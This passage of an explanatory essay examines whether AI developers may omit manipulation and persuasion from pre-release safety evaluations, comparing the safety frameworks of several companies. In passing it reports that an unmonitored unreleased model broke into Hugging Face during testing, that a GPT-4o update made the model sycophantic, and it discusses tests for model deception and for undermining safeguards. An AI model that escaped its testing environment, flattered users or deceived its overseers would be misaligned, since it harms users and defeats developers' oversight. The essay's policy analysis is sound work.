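# Whether AI developers may leave dangerous capabilities such as manipulation out of their model evaluations

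## What it means to leave a risk category out of a model's tests

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test them before release with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause serious harm. Developers sort these dangers into risk categories, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and largely decide for themselves which categories to test. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed persuasion from its list. Other developers had never included it, while Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation and began testing for it. These choices reflect a disagreement about whether a developer may leave such a risk to later monitoring, or to the rest of society, without first measuring the model's abilities.

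### From a test to a release decision

A capability evaluation is meant to find the worst that a determined person could get a model to do, whereas ordinary product testing checks whether a product works as intended. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators therefore test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people outside the company may later find better ways to elicit them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, lists psychological manipulation among the capabilities worth assessing. It also cautions that the science of such assessments is immature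 and that most of them tend to underestimate the worst case.

A developer's safety framework determines what a test result leads to. The framework is a published policy that states which risks the developer tests for, what thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model crosses them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, under which the developer must apply safeguards it specified beforehand if a model's measured ability in some area crosses a set level. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

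OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical capability shows how a risk category leads to a test. OpenAI writes a threat model for the category, describing who could cause what harm and how. In one scenario, people with only basic technical training use a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI uses the threat model to set a capability threshold. A model counts as "High" if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what they could have had from the tools of 2021. To test for this, specialists write questions on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI runs an automated version of the test on every covered model, and a score above a preset mark suggests that the model may have reached the threshold. Where doubt remains, OpenAI can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or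 probing by outside experts.

If the model is rated High, OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or limiting who gets access. If the model reaches a higher threshold, "Critical", the company must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

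Without a category, there is no threat model or threshold, so no test result can hold up a release under the framework. Developers choose the categories themselves. OpenAI uses the term Tracked Category for one that it measures for every covered release, and it applies five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new (meaning that people could not already cause it with older tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" here means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies set different limits on which risks qualify.

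According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' existing frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and give less weight to some prominent ones, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual images. Leaving out a risk category is therefore not unusual, and doesn't by itself show that a developer has been careless. The choice is no longer entirely the developer's, however, because rules in California, New York and the European Union now limit what a large developer can leave unaddressed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers built on the companies' own frameworks when they wrote these rules.

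### Four things that "excluding a category" can mean

People who say that a company "excludes" manipulation may have quite different practices in mind.

A company can leave a risk out by not listing it, but one document is poor evidence of what the whole company does. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate row for manipulation of the public. Anthropic leaves concerns outside the table to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. However, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy regulators. That framework includes harmful manipulation among its risk categories, and Anthropic describes a tiered system there for evaluating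 models against them.

A company may also list a risk without testing for it before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It sets capability tiers for the first three but not for harmful manipulation. OpenAI explains that it is still in the early stages of working out an approach, and that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". The dispute is mainly about this arrangement. OpenAI accepts that manipulation is dangerous, since its own definition includes influence operations and election interference, but it denies that a test before release is the right way to address it.

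A developer can also measure how persuasive a model is, and even publish the result, without ever setting a threshold for what is too high. When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, it said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. If that research finds something alarming, the company has no prior commitment to a particular response. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. NVIDIA's framework names persuasion and manipulation but is one of the three without thresholds. It instead gives each model a risk score, which determines how much documentation the model needs and how senior its approver must be.

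Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. That wording leaves a great deal to judgment, and Google calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI also calls its own approach exploratory, and both companies describe the field as nascent. Facing much the same uncertainty, Google set a provisional threshold with tests attached, while OpenAI set no threshold.

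Finally, a developer may test for a capability, assign a rating, and take no action on it. OpenAI's earlier framework rated models on persuasion, and recent models had reached "medium", as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). When OpenAI removed persuasion, it also abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings for all categories. It said these ratings had played no operational part in its work, which means that the medium rating for persuasion had triggered no action. The public therefore lost a regular measurement and the prospect that a later model would reach a level that did carry consequences, but it did not lose a safeguard that was then in force.

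The boundary between tests with and without consequences can be blurry. Google sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below each critical level, and a model that crosses it triggers a response plan. The plan may include moving the threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. This may be sensible when the first estimate was too cautious, but an outsider would find it hard to tell that case from one in which Google moved the threshold because the model had crossed it.

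### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense that most researchers use, is any attempt to change what people believe or do through communication. Manipulation is the unfair kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and works only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator avoids that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which is deliberately causing someone to believe something false, is one form of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which rearranges the setting in which a person chooses, are separate from manipulation.

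*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) imagines one AI model that gives a person the facts they need for a good decision about their health, and another that uses fear to push the person into a bad one. Ordinary conversations are seldom this easy to classify. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he needs the blood-pressure tablets his doctor prescribed. The chatbot truthfully tells him that untreated high blood pressure can cause strokes, then describes at length what it is like to lose the power of speech. He is frightened and takes the tablets. The chatbot's claims were true and the choice was good for him, but he may have made it mainly out of fear.

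The definitions classify this man's case differently. King defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, so the man's case falls outside it. Akbulut and colleagues focus on the process. For them, the case depends on whether the description helped him grasp a real risk or stopped him from weighing it, and a transcript of the conversation would not settle that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the person's full awareness to separate legitimate influence from manipulation, but acknowledges that researchers dispute where legitimate influence ends. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats emotional framing as an example of influence that can work apart from the merits of an argument, which would make the chatbot somewhat suspect. Many people would judge the same words more harshly if the company behind the chatbot earned a commission on the tablets.

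Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's ability to reason, and in their view it occurs whenever someone is manipulated, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. They measure process harm by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by efficacy, which is how often, or how far, the attempt changes what people believe or do. Efficacy does not fully separate fair persuasion from manipulation. The researchers call it "persuasive" efficacy because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to good arguments as well as to the tricks. European law leans towards outcomes, since its prohibition applies only where significant harm is at least likely.

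How a company defines manipulation also affects which safeguard seems natural. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation largely in terms of organised campaigns to sway public opinion. Such campaigns involve many accounts and leave traces over time, so monitoring is well suited to finding them. Google's threshold concerns what a model can do to the person talking with it, which researchers can at least try to reproduce with volunteers before release. Some of the disagreement about testing may come from the two companies having different kinds of manipulation in mind.

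### Who supplies the protection

Protection against a model's misuse can operate at three levels. Model-level safeguards are part of the model itself. For example, the developer may remove harmful material from the training data or train the model to refuse to write fraudulent messages. System-level safeguards are measures the developer places around the model, such as filtering inputs and outputs, checking who the users are, and monitoring use to decide which accounts to close. Societal remedies come from other people, as when legislatures pass laws, social media platforms take down fake accounts, publishers label synthetic content, and schools teach pupils to be wary of it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* summarises a similar scheme from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has four layers: training, deployment, post-deployment monitoring,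 and societal resilience. Here, deployment measures and later monitoring both count as system-level because the developer is responsible for both. Some measures involve more than one level. A developer can put a hidden watermark in everything its model produces, but the watermark protects people only if platforms or readers check for it.

OpenAI has given two reasons for not testing manipulation before release, and it is easy to run them together. In 2025 it wrote that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". In 2026 it pointed to monitoring after release. Both turn attention away from the pre-release test, but they assign the work to different people. If society must deal with the risk, the developer's remaining part is to help. OpenAI cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a body that sets standards for recording where digital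 content comes from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. If the developer promises to monitor, it keeps the duty and changes only when it carries it out. Others can then ask what it looks for and how fast it acts, and can hold it to account for what it misses. (The 2025 text mentioned monitoring as well, so OpenAI never relied on society alone.)

Monitoring also works only if the developer can see how people use the model. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy, cannot see how people use their copies, so it cannot honestly offer later monitoring as a substitute for an earlier test.

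A developer can also rely on society's defenses without leaving a risk out of its tests. Google keeps manipulation as a risk category and tests for it. But it reasons that "social defenses" against large-scale manipulation are viable and that the harm would build up slowly, so it concludes that it need not adopt the costliest measures against theft of the model.

Whether developers may leave manipulation out of their tests can mean whether they are permitted to or whether they ought to. What they are permitted to do depends on statutes, codes of practice they have signed, and promises they have published, so it can differ between California and Europe and change with the next amendment. What they ought to do depends on how much harm is at stake, whether a test could reveal it in time, and whether anyone else can take on the testing. An omission may be lawful but still reckless, and the law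 may also require a test that provides little information.

OpenAI and Anthropic make this split in their own documents, each keeping a voluntary framework separate from the one written for regulators. When OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, while the new document explained how its practices fit the law. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. At both companies, harmful manipulation is its own category in the document for regulators but not in the voluntary framework.

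## Which categories developers have left out, and why

For sixteen months, OpenAI treated persuasion as a danger that could block a release, then stopped. Most other developers never listed it as one, and few have explained why, so most of the published reasoning comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's reasons have changed over time.

### Persuasion in the first Preparedness Framework

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It described them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category covered static text, such as an article, as well as live conversation. OpenAI also placed its tests for deception and social engineering there. (Social engineering means tricking people into handing over secrets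 or access.)

The concern was largely that models would make strong persuasion easy to produce. It is normally scarce because it takes a lot of human effort, whether in a conversation on a voter's doorstep or in a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasion up to its level of skill with almost no human effort. OpenAI therefore rated each model by the most skilled human persuasion it could match.

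A "low" model was about as persuasive as the low-quality articles that are already common. A "medium" model was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a one-to-one conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared its likely effect on politics, marketing and fraud to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A "high" model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI called this a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

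The framework had no level between an opinion piece and a person who changes a country, though the two are very far apart. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and left the details of the tests for later.

OpenAI could still release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. One category was enough to trigger either limit, so a model rated high on persuasion would have stayed unreleased even if OpenAI had found it harmless in every other respect.

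### What the medium ratings led to

No model is known to have received a high rating on persuasion. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, received a medium rating. ConductAtlas' *Persuasion and Influence Operations Risk*, a third-party summary, describes this as not severe enough to block release but serious enough to disclose.

OpenAI's *Deep research system card* gives the fullest explanation of a medium rating. It is the safety report for the model behind deep research, a ChatGPT feature launched in February 2025 that searches the web and writes long reports. The card reports that human graders usually preferred the model's arguments to those of people on a debating forum, placing it at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers. OpenAI still rated it medium, partly because it was slow, expensive to run and subject to tight usage limits. Someone planning a mass campaign would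 probably choose a cheaper, faster model.

This was a judgment about the product as well as the model's ability. The argument would weaken if OpenAI made the same model faster and cheaper, even if its writing did not improve.

Safeguards could also do less to lower the rating for persuasion than for the other categories. When OpenAI tested deep research on detailed questions about making biological weapons, the version with safeguards reliably refused, and it scored zero on the steps that involve physical work. The model did not refuse on the persuasion tests, so OpenAI treated the released version as showing its full ability. Ordinary users want help writing good arguments. If a later model had been rated high on persuasion, OpenAI would have found it hard to lower the score without removing a useful function, although it could still have made the model refuse narrower requests.

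OpenAI later said that medium ratings had played no operational part in its work, but in February 2025 it had cited medium ratings in all four categories as one reason for strengthening its safeguards. The new measures included training the model to refuse political persuasion tasks, and extra monitoring and investigation of suspected influence operations. The framework did not require these measures.

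### Whether persuasion delayed the deep research API

One episode looked like stronger evidence that the persuasion category could affect a release. When OpenAI published the deep research report, it offered the model in ChatGPT but not through its API, which outside companies use to build a model into their own software. The report's original wording connected this to OpenAI's unfinished work on persuasion. The connection seemed plausible because an API would have removed some of the practical limits that made deep research unattractive for mass campaigns.

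OpenAI withdrew the statement linking its persuasion research to its decision about the API the same day. According to a correction in TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI said that it had worded the report incorrectly and that the research was separate from the decision. The company then changed the text, and the current version of the report does not connect the two.

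OpenAI later made deep research versions of two newer models, o3 and o4-mini, available through its API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. By then, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI's correction, but also with the company having held the model back over persuasion and then changed its mind. Without other evidence, the episode doesn't show that the persuasion category delayed a release.

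In its February 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it was "actively working to reconsider" its approach to these tests because they missed much of what matters in real-world persuasion. Besides the quality of the text, it said, persuasion depends on how someone tailors the content to individuals, how widely they distribute it, and how often people see it. The influence operations that OpenAI had detected on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

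### The removal of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of the framework, which left out persuasion. In the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation "as a critical risk". OpenAI made the narrower claim that the framework was for risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It gave this reason in addition to its appeal to systemic or societal solutions.

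OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. The mention of severe harm suggests severity, but the 2023 framework defined catastrophic risk in much the same terms, and OpenAI included persuasion then. The company's view of persuasion therefore changed more than its threshold for harm, and the new framework contains no estimate or scenario that would explain why.

Part of the explanation may be a new criterion in the framework. To qualify, a harm must now be immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to public trust, however large, would probably not meet this criterion, and neither would an influence campaign that investigators could interrupt. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published two months earlier, informed its criteria.

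The second version also introduced a lower tier, called Research Categories, for dangers that do not meet all the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these dangers, improving its measurements and sharing summaries of its findings where it can. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to this tier, partly because it could not fully study them outside classified settings.

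OpenAI did not move persuasion to the lower tier. Persuasion was a natural candidate, because OpenAI had just written in the deep research report that its measurements of persuasion needed work. In the lower tier, persuasion would have stayed under the Safety Advisory Group's review and could have returned to the main list. The tier exists for capabilities that are hard to measure, so leaving persuasion out of it too suggests that difficulty of measurement was not the deciding reason.

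Parts of the old category remain under other headings. Social engineering is now part of Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category that concerns models carrying out long operations, such as cyberattacks, without human direction. Deception is part of Undermining Safeguards, which concerns models that work against the controls placed on them. OpenAI therefore still studies how a model might trick people as a step toward some other catastrophe. The framework no longer covers people who use a model to sway the public, or a model that manipulates its users when no larger catastrophe is involved.

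### What OpenAI put in its place

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, listed three ways the company would handle persuasion from then on. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate political views. Its usage policy restricts political campaigning and lobbying. The company also investigates misuse, which includes working to detect and disrupt influence operations. The framework itself also mentions OpenAI's work on recording where digital content comes from.

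These measures are largely about politics, whereas the 2023 category also covered marketing, scams and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one person). OpenAI has general rules against fraud, so it had not left those uses unregulated, but such rules apply equally however persuasive a model is. The old framework required OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model was, and the result could stop a release.

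The difficulty of testing persuasion may also have played a part, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason. OpenAI said it was improving its models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Recruiting people to judge arguments takes time, which is harder to fit into a faster release schedule. For o3-mini, a smaller model released in January 2025, OpenAI ran two persuasion tests with human participants on a nearly finished version, but ran its automated tests on the final version. The *o3-mini system card* applies the results from the human tests to the launched model.

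### Flattery and emotional reliance

Ten days after dropping persuasion, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. In its account of the failure, published in May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and said it would add one. It also said that behavioural problems, including deception and personality, could block future launches.

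In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. A test for emotional reliance looks for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot or replace a person's relationships and daily life.

Both behaviours overlap with manipulation. A model that flatters a user may win agreement without offering good reasons, and emotional reliance was one of the features OpenAI had found in real influence operations. OpenAI is therefore again testing for some of what people fear from manipulative AI, but under other names.

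The new tests, though, measure what a model tends to do, whereas the 2023 category covered how persuasive a model could be when someone deliberately used it to persuade people. A model could pass every sycophancy test and still write excellent propaganda on request. The new tests are also outside the Preparedness Framework, so they have no High or Critical threshold with safeguards specified in advance.

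### The framework since August 2026

OpenAI announced further changes in August 2026, after two events unrelated to persuasion. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

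OpenAI slowed its own work because of a measured ability in cybersecurity, which is a Tracked Category. Under the framework, no finding about persuasion could now have that effect.

The events also show the risk of relying on a company's expectations of its model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

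Constantin called the planned change to the framework a rewrite. OpenAI said more mildly that it "will evolve" the document to bring its safeguards for training and release together. The announcement does not mention persuasion, and it mentions deception only as something a badly aligned model might do to its developers.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which leaves out persuasion, appears to have remained in force as of early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and linked to that framework, which OpenAI (2026) also used in its safety report for GPT-6 Astra. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* organised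 the company's safeguards by stage, from research to public release.

### How other developers treat manipulation

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's removal. Its researchers had tested models for persuasion and deception in early 2024, but the framework had not included a threshold for either. The company presented the addition as putting its earlier research on manipulation into practice, and promised more work on measurement.

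Anthropic took a third position in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. In a note, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said it was still consulting experts and did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. This implies that its decision could change as research improves. Its 2026 policy still makes no commitment on persuasion.

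Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) published frameworks in 2025 that focus on weapons, cyberattacks and, in most cases, models that act beyond human control. Meta limits its framework to new catastrophic outcomes that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. Microsoft handles risks outside its short list through its general responsible AI programme. None of the four sets a threshold for persuasion or gives a specific argument for leaving it out.

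Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, includes persuasion and manipulation in its 2025 framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. When the laboratory tested a range of recent models, it placed most of them in the yellow zone in this category and none beyond the red line.

| Developer and framework | Treatment of manipulation | Stated reason for leaving it out |
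|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | Own category, exploratory threshold and tests | Does not leave it out |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Own category, with tests | Does not leave it out |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No category since April 2025 | Does not meet the criteria for severe harm; many solutions are societal |
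| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | No threshold; appears in a separate framework for regulators | In 2024: too little understanding of the capability. Now: a matter for usage policy and research on societal impacts |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | No category; covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Nothing specific; general limit to catastrophic, new outcomes |
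| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | No category; covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy | Nothing specific; other risks fall to its general programme |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) | No category; covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Nothing specific |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | No category for swaying the public; limits the model's own dishonesty | Nothing specific |

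A comparison of this kind can easily mislead, as the row for xAI shows. The company tests whether its models lie when a prompt pressures them to, because a dishonest model would be harder to control. A reader who searched the framework for "deception" would find a test and a limit, but neither shows whether a person could use the model to deceive others.

The table also covers only safety frameworks, so a company with no entry for manipulation may still forbid it in its terms of use or have a research team that studies it.

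### The kinds of reason developers give

Developers who have explained the omission give reasons of four kinds, and different evidence would count against each.

Some developers say that the harm is not severe enough. This was OpenAI's main argument in April 2025, and Meta's general criteria point the same way. The argument depends heavily on how harm is measured. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election has no obvious equivalent in any of these. In 2023 the company had described influence over elections as the mark of a high-risk model. A critic would have to show that persuasion could plausibly lead to losses that are severe enough by OpenAI's measure, or else argue that the measure is wrong.

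Others say that nobody can yet measure the danger well enough. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024. OpenAI came close to giving it in the deep research report, and again in 2026 when it said its approach to manipulation was at an early stage. Of the four reasons, this is in principle the easiest to overcome, because better tests would remove it. It is also a weak reason for dropping the subject from a framework, because OpenAI's Research Categories and Google's exploratory threshold both allow a developer to keep a subject in its framework while the tests are still immature.

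Only OpenAI, among these companies, argues that much of the work is someone else's responsibility. Its appeal to systemic or societal solutions would be stronger if those solutions existed and worked without information from the developer. Google also relies on society's defences, but it still runs the tests.

The remaining reason is that the developer can deal with the problem better after release. OpenAI relied on this most clearly in 2026, when it pointed to monitoring, and Anthropic has used its usage policy in a similar way. The reason has some merit, because if influence operations work through repetition and wide distribution, as OpenAI found, some of the evidence will appear only once people are using the model. But a monitoring team must still decide what to look for and how urgently to act, and knowing how capable the model is would make those decisions easier.

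These reasons can conflict. If OpenAI cannot yet measure how persuasion works in the real world, it has limited reason to be confident that the harm will stay below its threshold. It could rely instead on the misuse it has seen so far, but that evidence comes from past models and the campaigns it detected.

It is also unclear what would lead OpenAI to make persuasion a Tracked Category. A risk must meet all five criteria, so failing any one is enough to exclude it, and OpenAI has not said whether persuasion fails one or several. If a researcher showed that AI persuasion could cause enormous losses, OpenAI might still exclude it because the harm was too slow. It might also exclude persuasion despite a reliable test, if it judged that the harm being measured was not severe enough.

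## The case for leaving manipulation out

OpenAI has defended its omission of persuasion in a few sentences spread over two documents, without saying which of its criteria persuasion fails. Further arguments come from reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and from academics who argued in 2024 that developers look for misuse in the wrong place. Together, these sources supply five independent arguments, some of which don't justify leaving persuasion out completely.

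### Argument 1: a framework for catastrophes should cover few risks

- A framework that can halt a release should cover only risks that meet a very high bar.
- Persuasion does not meet that bar.
- The developer should therefore handle persuasion somewhere else.

In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains that it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. It deals with many lesser harms by other means. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that companies should reserve such demanding frameworks for dangers that ordinary risk management may not contain. Governments rank risks similarly. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

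The Forum sees developers converging on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. In April 2026, Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as a more rigorous version of its first framework. The new version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, but still not persuasion.

OpenAI's five criteria determine whether persuasion meets the bar. The first is that the risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion probably meets this criterion, since a campaign could, for example, lead millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic. This scenario may be unlikely, but the Forum's similar criterion allows unlikely scenarios if the harm would be catastrophic.

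OpenAI considers a risk *measurable* if it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Persuasion can clearly be measured to some extent, since Google DeepMind has developed manipulation tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). But a measurable effect on volunteers would not meet OpenAI's criterion unless the test scores were also a good guide to the chance of severe harm outside the laboratory.

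A risk counts as *severe* only if it could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The vaccine campaign might qualify if the model were persuasive enough. A stolen election would qualify only if someone could trace deaths or losses on that scale to the result.

The *net new* criterion seems to exclude persuasion, because it rules out outcomes that people could already achieve with the tools of 2021, and propaganda is far older than that. However, OpenAI also treats an outcome as new if the same kind of actor could not previously have achieved it at that scale or cost, or at all. A campaign that once needed a government department would therefore count as new if one person could run it cheaply.

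Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, and most persuasion is slow enough for opponents to answer it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposed the removal, concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that this was the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion. He accepts that there is good reason to leave a harm out of a framework for catastrophes if people can deal with it after it starts.

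Mowshowitz replies that persuasion can take away people's ability to repair the harm, because a highly persuasive model may have persuaded the people who would have to stop it to leave it alone. He thinks this could begin well below the "critical" level that OpenAI described in 2023, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI has also published little to support its view that the risk falls short. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other risks in its 2026 governance framework, but not yet for manipulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, criticises Anthropic's 2024 explanation that persuasion was not yet well enough understood, because poor understanding is a reason to study a risk further. According to the review, a company that excludes a risk should cite research,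 its own published threat modelling, or a review by named outside experts. OpenAI's explanation for excluding persuasion cites none of these.

The result also depends on which harms count. The Forum quotes the definition of a catastrophe used by FEMA, the US disaster agency, which includes severe effects on "national morale, and/or government functions". A manipulated election could meet that definition without causing any deaths. A developer can set a high threshold for harm and still include manipulation, as Google DeepMind (2025) did when it introduced its manipulation threshold.

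### Argument 2: the harm does not lie in the model

- Whether a persuasive message does harm depends on who sends it, who receives it, how widely it spreads and what it is for.
- A test of the model before release cannot reveal those facts.
- Such a test therefore cannot establish whether the model is safe to release.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), a year before OpenAI removed persuasion. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In one of their examples, a phishing email tells an employee that a deadline is close and asks her to open an attachment. The same text appears in thousands of honest emails, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could prevent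 a model from writing any phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

Disinformation raises the same difficulty, even if a developer could train a model never to state a falsehood. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had about 50 times the effect of false content. A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context himself.

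Monitoring after release avoids part of this problem. An analyst can judge an account by hundreds of requests instead of one, and can use a campaign found on social media as evidence of the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model. Their reasoning supports OpenAI's later statement that monitoring suits influence operations better than tests before release. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn also thought it seemed reasonable for OpenAI to rely on its terms of service, because persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

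However, it is hard to justify leaving out persuasion in particular with this argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to biological weapons as well. They write that most of a would-be terrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped him would be to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. OpenAI tests for biological capability anyway. To justify leaving out only persuasion on these grounds, OpenAI would have to show that context matters much more for persuasion. That may be true, since a dangerous laboratory procedure is easier to recognise than a dangerous opinion piece, but it is a difference of degree.

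Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for testing. They want testers to stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes, and to find out what attackers will soon be able to do. For disinformation, they suggest building a bot that can hold a persuasive political conversation over a long period, so that others can prepare defences. They want outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason to avoid it. A developer that found a dangerous ability it could not remove would have to admit that it knew about it when it released the model.

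They also limit their claim mainly to misuse. The claim fits a propagandist who publishes a model's text elsewhere, but it fits less well when the model manipulates the person it is talking to, because much of the relevant context is then in the conversation, where a tester can observe it. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

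### Argument 3: crossing a threshold would trigger nothing useful

- A capability threshold is worth having only if crossing it leads to a safeguard that reduces the risk.
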